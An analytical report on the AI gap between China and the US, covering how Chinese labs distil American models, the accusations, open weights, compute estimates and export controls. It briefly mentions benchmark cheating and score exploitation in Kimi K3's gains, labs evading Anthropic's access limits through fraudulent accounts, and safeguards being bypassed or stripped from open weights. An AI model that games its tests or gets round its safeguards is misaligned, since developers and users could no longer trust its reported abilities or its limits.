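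Next the lab filters what it has collected. A program can check the answers to mathematics and coding problems, and a strong model can grade the rest. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate the answers, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

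Training on the filtered examples is called supervised fine-tuning. A typical dataset has about a million prompts. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset, has 1.2 million prompts and about ten billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Some Chinese models occasionally introduce themselves as Claude because they learned at this stage to predict text in which Claude gave its name.

In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the student attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The teacher's answers cannot replace these attempts, because the student has to learn from what it does itself, including its mistakes. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, attributes the real leaps in ability to this stage. A model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce,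 and Beren sees the teacher's answers mainly as an easy way to get the first few successes.

### What a student can learn from its teacher

DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into four smaller Qwen models to test how much of R1's ability they would gain. The training used about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
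|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but trails it by 24 points on the harder AIME problems. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, the students' GPQA scores would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and their MATH scores hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not close it.

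Distillation is a partial substitute for chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appealed to labs because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Lambert adds that a lab can pay for answers as it goes, and that accessing a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where the teacher model is well ahead, such as research-level physics.

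Distillation transfers less of what long tasks require. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a model which only copies another's behaviour degrades badly over many steps, because it has had little practice at recovering from its own errors. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. This weakness barely shows up on benchmarks made of short questions, which fits UK AISI's finding that Chinese models come closest to the frontier on short, self-contained hacking problems.

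Imitation also provides no examples of tasks the teacher model cannot or will not do. Reinforcement learning can still take the student model past its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was for a time stronger than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He thinks a Chinese lab is unlikely to pass the American frontier in the same way, but he does not rule it out.

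A lab that uses distillation still needs its own chips to train the student model and serve it to customers. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand.

### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had been distilling their models, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot focused on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

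Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through IP addresses, payment details and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

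Lambert estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model meaningfully. Nearly all the tokens went to MiniMax and Moonshot. He calls DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges negligible, and it is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. He also warns that volume is a crude measure, because training on a strong teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse.

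In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He said the copies sold for less than the originals but did not match their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). By July, Anthropic had added Alibaba and Z.ai to the companies it accused of distillation, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

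Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They advised American companies to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

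Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain the entry, though the agencies do not mention any.

They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to matter, because it went on sale only about five weeks before K3's launch and US export controls restricted it for part of that time. But Mowshowitz thinks much of the distillation probably came from Fable. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning is organised like Claude's. These findings are good evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, but they don't show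 which version it used.

### The Chinese reply

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies train on American outputs, but described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports one such case, in which Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling.

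Thinking Machines was legally permitted to use Kimi, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Breaking those terms does not necessarily break the law, and the Reuters investigation states that distillation is not illegal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal.

American officials raised distillation privately with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended it as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne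 as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

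### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The dependence share is the fraction of Chinese progress that would disappear if American models stopped improving. Nobody has measured it. The most specific numbers come from Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, who guessed after Kimi K3's release what had produced its "outsized benchmark gains". Mowshowitz reprints the list:

| Suggested cause | Share of the gains |
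|---|---|
| Tuning the model for benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning it for common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting faults in how tests are scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New techniques that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Genuine gains on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech guesses that, of the 15% for distillation, 3% comes from copying Claude's outputs directly, 5% from data that Moonshot generated itself and had frontier models grade, and 7% from using frontier models as judges to discard its own model's weaker attempts. On this guess, Moonshot gained more from using American models to grade its work than from copying their outputs.

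The 15% concerns one model's unusually high scores and is not an estimate of the dependence share. Leech thinks much of the increase was not real ability. Excluding benchmark tuning and cheating, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 55 points, or about 27%. In *America First*, mtslive used Leech's figures to suggest that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, but conceded that this was speculation and asked for a proper metric.

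Epoch's guess about compute implies that distillation plays a larger role. If distillation triples the effective compute of a lab's chips, it closes about half of a tenfold compute disadvantage, measured on the logarithmic scale that researchers usually use to plot capability against compute.

Beren argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese labs much. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that reinforcement learning alone could turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model without a teacher's worked examples, though less efficiently. Western labs buy worked solutions from human experts, and Beren expects that Chinese labs could do the same at home. They distil instead because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback, which would be worse for independent labs such as Moonshot than for large technology companies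 with their own data.

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he judges that it made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. He and Beren have both built models with synthetic data and are not neutral. But they explain which stage of training distillation affects and by how much, whereas the three agencies infer its importance mainly from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. As Mowshowitz points out, Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. The evidence therefore better supports the view that distillation is a useful shortcut than the agencies' claim that it is the core of Chinese development.

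The dependence share could still be large even if distillation contributes little, because Chinese labs also learn from American ones which ideas work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Chinese labs use American models as tools, too. According to the agencies, MiniMax wrote some of its internal software with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Blocking distillation would not stop either kind of help. And if American models stopped improving, Chinese labs could still distill the existing ones.

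### Did Kimi K3 miss what Claude would not teach?

Kimi K3's weak hacking results could help test how much it learned from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples of such help. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 scored less than half as much as the best American models at exploiting browser flaws, despite coming close to them on general benchmarks. The government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that no distiller could easily have accessed.

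Withheld answers could plausibly explain part of the cyber gap, but nobody has isolated their effect, and other results count against the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by almost as much on abstract puzzles and on rewriting programs as on hacking, and American models have no reason to refuse the first two. Mowshowitz reports that Fable refused most of the questions in OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a computational biology test, yet K3 beat both Opus and GPT-5.5 on it, the opposite of what the theory predicts. K3 may be weaker at hacking because Moonshot left it out of the training data, or because K3 is worse at long chains of reasoning.

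### What Chinese labs invented

Chinese labs have also contributed techniques that developers elsewhere now use. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so the same chips can handle longer documents or more users.

DeepSeek also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the score for attempt i is

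A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the first kind and less likely to repeat the second. Earlier methods usually needed another large model to estimate how well each attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it, which saves memory and compute.

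Moonshot built K3 around two newer designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which change how information moves through a long text and between a model's layers. K3 also activates only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", at a time. Moonshot says these changes, with better data and training methods, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluator Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

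These inventions are good evidence of talent, but they narrow the gap less than their quality might suggest because Chinese labs publish them. American labs can adopt a published technique and run it on ten times as many chips. Epoch AI makes the general point that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a technique. Leech thought that Western labs already had equivalents of most of K3's new techniques, which is why he credited original ideas with only 10% of its gains. Kimi Delta Attention resembles a design that academic researchers published in late 2024. Distillation, by contrast, helps the weaker side more, because the owner of the best model has no better one to copy.

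### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese companies began publishing their weights for practical reasons, according to Lambert, who has visited several of the labs. They needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco who would otherwise have ignored them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, adds that few people would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the frontier, and that the companies lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. When the weights are public, other companies can supply the computing power. If Ball is right, American export controls helped to produce the open models that now worry American officials.

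Competition then led more companies to release open weights. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* describes open models as a distribution strategy that increases a company's share of developers and the demand for Chinese cloud services and chips. Lambert compares this to China's approach to cars and solar panels, in which companies won customers first and expected profits later. The leading American labs have the opposite incentive because they depend on subscriptions and paid access, and publishing their best weights would give away their main product.

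### What happens after a release

Once a model's weights are public, other labs can build on the finished model by fine-tuning it, studying its design, or training their own models on its outputs. Developers can adopt an open model quickly. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, went from 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to ATOM report figures quoted by Sequoia Capital.

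An open model is also a more convenient teacher than Claude. Developers can run it without fake accounts and read its full probabilities, which allows distillation in the original, stricter sense. Its reasoning is visible, and its owner cannot cut anyone off. If Moonshot distils Claude and then publishes Kimi, other labs can use Kimi to train some of Claude's behaviour into their own models without contacting Anthropic. Lambert says that critics call this "distillation washing", though he suspects that developers may choose open teachers because they are easier to work with. American companies would have to stop every distillation campaign to prevent this spread, because a single successful one can help all the labs.

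Open weights may also narrow the gap by slowing the leaders. Ball calls them "inherently decelerationist", because cheap alternatives reduce the profits that frontier companies can invest in their next models. Ball works for one of those companies, but Lambert, who favours open models, agrees that they have this effect. He does not expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

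A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. When researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government could temporarily restrict access because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can do that with Kimi K3, because other people would keep their copies even if Moonshot deleted its download page. They would also keep any changes they had made, including the removal of safeguards. According to The Decoder, UK AISI calls the resulting danger from hacking skills "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In July, Trump administration officials discussed banning advanced Chinese models in the United States. A ban could keep American companies from using K3, but people abroad would still have the weights.

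Running K3 still requires substantial hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, which is more memory than any single AI chip has, so users must own or rent a powerful server. This excludes most individuals but few companies, universities or governments, and would not stop a well-funded criminal group. The hardware requirement also makes K3 less of a bargain than earlier open models. Moonshot's own service charges only modestly less for K3 than the American companies charge for Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol.

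Western companies publish weights too. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to Counterpoint Research, American companies with a reason to publish weights, such as Thinking Machines and Nvidia, had not yet matched K3 when it came out in July.

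### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

In the spring of 2026 it looked as though Chinese labs might stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed since mid-2024 while publishing smaller ones, and in April Epoch saw signs that it was becoming more closed. In May Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary.

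The evidence from July points the other way. In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China was committed to open-source AI and to spreading the technology around the world, though he also spoke of the need for control. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Days later Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Mowshowitz thinks Alibaba changed course for commercial reasons, without direct pressure from Beijing, because its closed models had not been good enough to win paying customers.

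Xi may abandon his commitment if Beijing comes to consider a model dangerous. Lambert infers that Chinese officials follow the risks closely and do not yet find them serious. Ball was surprised that Beijing allows the release of models as strong as K3, and he attributes this mostly to its failure to grasp how powerful AI may become. Mowshowitz expects the government to tolerate openness for as long as it can and then clamp down hard, as it did during the Covid pandemic. In July he thought an open model would probably match Claude Mythos Preview by the end of the year unless Beijing intervened.

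## How large is the American lead in computing power, and what is it worth?

Chinese labs rely on distillation and on one another's published weights partly because they are short of chips. According to recent estimates, the United States has about seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. This lead lets American companies run many more copies of their models, but it speeds up their research by much less than sevenfold. The lead is also smaller between the two countries' largest single projects than between the countries as a whole.

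### The estimates

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the American lead in computing power at 9 to 1. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly 7 to 1 in November. Older figures are mostly lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1, though it also gave the US lead as "roughly 10 times more compute capacity". The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

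*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the think tank CSIS, projects that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Counting chips understates the gap because American chips are more powerful. RAND estimates, for example, that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If the average American chip did two to three times the work of the average Chinese one, the CSIS count would imply that the United States had about six to nine times China's computing power, in line with the other estimates.

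| Source | Date | What it measures | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Share of the world's advanced AI chips | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | May 2025 | Total compute capacity | 6.4 to 1, or "roughly 10" |
| CSIS | End of 2025, projected | Number of chips, whatever their power | 3 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026, projected | Compute added during the year | 31 to 1, 10 to 1 or 2 to 1, depending on policy |
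| Parrack | October 2026 | Total AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Total compute capacity | 7 to 1 |

None of these totals is exact. CSIS leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese labs have had more compute than it counted. Harithas also expects China to hide some of its capacity, perhaps by putting data centres at aluminium smelter sites, where their electricity use would not stand out.

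### Stock and flow

The figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, differ greatly from the others because they measure the compute each country adds in a year, while the other estimates measure all the compute a country has. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* relays three of the institute's scenarios for 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would be 10 to 1. If Washington also let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip that was then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1.

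Each year's new compute changes a country's total only gradually. Suppose the United States starts with nine units of compute and China with one, and the United States adds another nine within a year. If the United States adds 31 times as much as China, China gains only 0.3 units and the American lead in total compute grows to 14 to 1. If it adds 10 times as much, the lead hardly changes. If it adds twice as much, China gains 4.5 units and the lead drops to about 3 to 1. Astral Codex Ten therefore exaggerates when it says freer sales would reduce a 30-fold American advantage to 1.7-fold, but a single year of such sales could still remove most of the lead.

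Actual policy in 2026 probably fell between the second and third scenarios. Washington allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies while federal investigators were examining whether others had illegally rerouted chips.

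### From chips to research speed

Researchers often cannot tell whether a new training method works until they have used chips to train a model with it. A lab with more chips can run more of these experiments at once. As AI takes over more of the research, the number of chips also determines how many copies of a model a lab can use for it, since each copy needs chips to run.

Doubling the chips does not double the speed, though, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that one leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart may amount to "something like" 1.9 times faster research. If speed rises as a fixed power of compute, then

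speed advantage = (compute advantage)^a, with a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

With an exponent of 0.5, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab needs about four times its rival's compute to work twice as fast. Parrack considers an option in which the United States sets its research compute at twice China's, which would make American research about 1.4 times as fast as China's. Even the full ninefold advantage, if the United States pooled it in one project, would make American research only about three times as fast.

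To convert a speed advantage into months, suppose two labs start level, the American one works 1.4 times as fast, and neither copies the other. After a year, the American lab has made as much progress as the Chinese lab will make in 17 months, so the Chinese lab will need another five months to match a model the American lab releases that day. The backward-looking lag, which CAISI and Epoch use to measure the gap, would be about three and a half months, because the Chinese lab is where the American lab was after eight and a half months.

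The exponent is a rough guess, and it is unclear how far compute, rather than labour, limits research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute is the only bottleneck, partly to simplify its model. The paper acknowledges that the model would stop being accurate if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly through better software alone. Even then, those systems would need chips to run on, so the side with more compute would keep some advantage.

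The AI Futures Project also thinks compute matters much more than talent. It modelled a workforce that AI had made a thousand times larger, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress would speed up only 25-fold because the workers would lack the compute to test their ideas. It argues that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent therefore "barely even registers". But if research speed grows as a power of workforce size, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, so a fourfold talent advantage would speed up research 1.9 times, as much as Parrack expects from the American lab's extra chips. A better reason to discount China's larger talent pool is that American labs recruit from the whole world. Wang notes that they attract many researchers from China, partly by offering them more compute.

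In practice, Chinese labs have fallen behind less than these calculations predict. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, well above the measured lag of four to eight months. Epoch found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of that spending went to serving customers, but if the full advantage carried over to research, the square-root rule would make Anthropic about three times as fast, and Z.ai would fall about eight months further behind each year. Yet in July 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. Distillation and published research probably explain much of the difference, because they let a slower lab skip work that a faster one has already done.

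### Compute for running models

The compute advantage matters more in deployment, or running finished models for customers, companies and governments. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, if each needs the same amount of compute. The United States could therefore keep a large advantage even if Chinese models were equally good. Parrack applies the same reasoning to security, where a ninefold compute advantage would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

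He also calculates that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match this with a small part of its own compute, and the United States would have roughly 17 times as much left for deployment as China. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one and each country uses 0.5 units for research, China keeps 0.5 and the United States keeps 8.5, which is 17 times what China has left and 8.5 times China's total.

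The figure of 17 is based on American research using only 0.5 units in total. If four American labs each used that much, seven units would remain, or 14 times what China has left. If each of the four used twice the Chinese amount to gain the 1.4-fold speed advantage, the ratio would be 10 to 1. With the AI Futures Project's national ratio of 5 to 1 and a single American research programme, the deployment ratio would be 9 to 1. The United States keeps a large deployment advantage in all these cases, but 17 is near the top of the range.

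To run many more models, American labs would also have to change how they use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a lab that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. A lab like that would have to move much of its compute out of research.

The value of the American lead also depends on how well businesses and armies use the chips. Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese strategy as accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them to work faster in factories, robots and drones. China already leads in many kinds of advanced manufacturing, so although it would have fewer AI workers, each might accomplish more there.

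### What if China pools its chips?

Harithas of CSIS argues that China needs only one lab with enough compute to match the best American lab, so national totals are the wrong measure. He thinks China already has enough chips to build a cluster of 100,000, about the size of the largest American training clusters when he wrote. He expects that it could keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

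China could narrow the gap between the leading projects by pooling its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10%, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading American company to have 15% to 20% by then. The United States would have five times as much compute as China, but its leading project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. By the square-root rule, American research would be only 20% to 40% faster. With Parrack's newer national ratio, and with each project holding the same share of its country's compute, the American project would have about three times as much compute as the Chinese one and work about 1.7 times as fast.

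Pooling China's chips in a national project would take them from Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, leaving fewer for their customers and for competing research ideas. There is little sign that China has done this. Moonshot makes some of China's best models and was still renting compute abroad in November 2026, which would be odd if it could draw on a national pool.

RAND accepts that China can match individual American models, and compares it to a manufacturer with few production lines that can still make one flagship product. CSIS expects this to become impossible eventually, because it projects that training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, more than China will be able to pool from smuggled, modified and domestic ones. The two disagree mainly about how much it matters if one Chinese lab keeps up until then. It matters far more to anyone worried about a single dangerous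 model than to anyone comparing the two economies.

### Chinese chips and Chinese electricity

Huawei makes China's best AI chips, but has depended on foreign manufacturing to produce them. According to RAND, a Chinese front company got about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the export controls. These gave China as much computing power as about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas even the highest estimates of smuggling were in the tens of thousands of chips. CSIS lists 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 as domestic production, but the chip models it names are the ones that TSMC's dies made possible, so the figure overstates what Chinese factories could make on their own.

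China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, has made fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips with older equipment by printing each fine pattern in several passes. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which only the Dutch company ASML has mastered. CSIS reports that Huawei is testing a prototype system and was aiming for volume production in 2027. The AI Futures Project is more sceptical, and expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips at home in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and possibly not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment.

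China has a clear advantage in electricity, which could partly make up for its weaker chips, since a cluster of Huawei chips uses more power than an equivalent Nvidia cluster. But spare power is of little use without enough chips. The AI Futures Project does not expect energy to hold back the United States much by 2027 or 2028, though it thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came only in the 2030s. The American compute lead is therefore more dependable over the next two or three years than over the next ten.

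### The export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the controls have had many gaps. RAND describes how errors in the first rules let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips that helped DeepSeek rise, and how Chinese companies stockpiled high-speed memory after industry leaked a planned restriction. Smugglers brought in more chips, especially through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls still raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%.

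Chinese companies found it simpler to rent chips abroad than to smuggle them, and the November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) is meant to stop such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents.

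The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the chips in the 100,000-chip clusters that CSIS describes. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several of them.

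Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies are exempt. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals are open to dispute. BIS is accepting comments until January 19.

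Congress may add more restrictions. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three measures, the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would prevent something like the Institute for Progress's 2-to-1 scenario during that time. It would not by itself end the H200 sales that Washington already allows.

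### How the controls could change the lag

Moonshot is especially exposed to the rule on remote access because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

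Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One anonymous source told Reuters (via The Business Times) that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. GLM-5.5 was therefore late before the rule could have had much effect. The source's account is also evidence, though from only one person, that distillation matters more to Z.ai than Lambert and Beren's general arguments would imply.

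Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. On Epoch's day-by-day measure, the lag grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese model. If China had only one leading lab, doubling its release interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before each release. China has several leading labs that release at different times, so a delay at one matters less. But the new rule affects every leading lab that rents large amounts of compute abroad.

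A forecast Ahmed covered in November, that the lag could widen to as much as nine months, is therefore plausible. That would be only slightly longer than the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic about Chinese companies' prospects. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that Chinese labs' chances of catching up by 2028 depend on whether Washington tightens its controls on chips and distillation.

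These forecasts assume that Washington enforces the rule and grants few licences, and that Chinese labs do not find substitutes. In late November, Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests that their operators expect to lose business. Z.ai, meanwhile, released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others three to four times that size. The company's description of GLM-5.2 proved too generous, but if this claim is even partly right, Z.ai has made up for some of the chips it cannot get.

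## If only Western labs slowed, would Chinese labs overtake them?

Tighter chip rules would slow Chinese labs, whereas a unilateral slowdown would hold back American ones. Whether Chinese labs would then overtake them depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. If Chinese labs advance at the same speed regardless of what American labs do, they would gain a month on them for every month of delay. If Chinese labs advance by distilling the models OpenAI and Anthropic release and copying the American ideas that work, their progress would slow too.

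As mtslive points out, the people who warn that China would overtake a slower America are sometimes the same people who say that Chinese models advance by copying American ones. These claims are in tension, because if Chinese models depend on American ones, slowing the American ones might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. The US security agencies that call distillation the core of Chinese development should therefore expect a slowdown to shrink America's lead less than Speaker Johnson fears. Someone who thinks distillation helps only modestly, as Beren does, can worry about being overtaken without contradiction.

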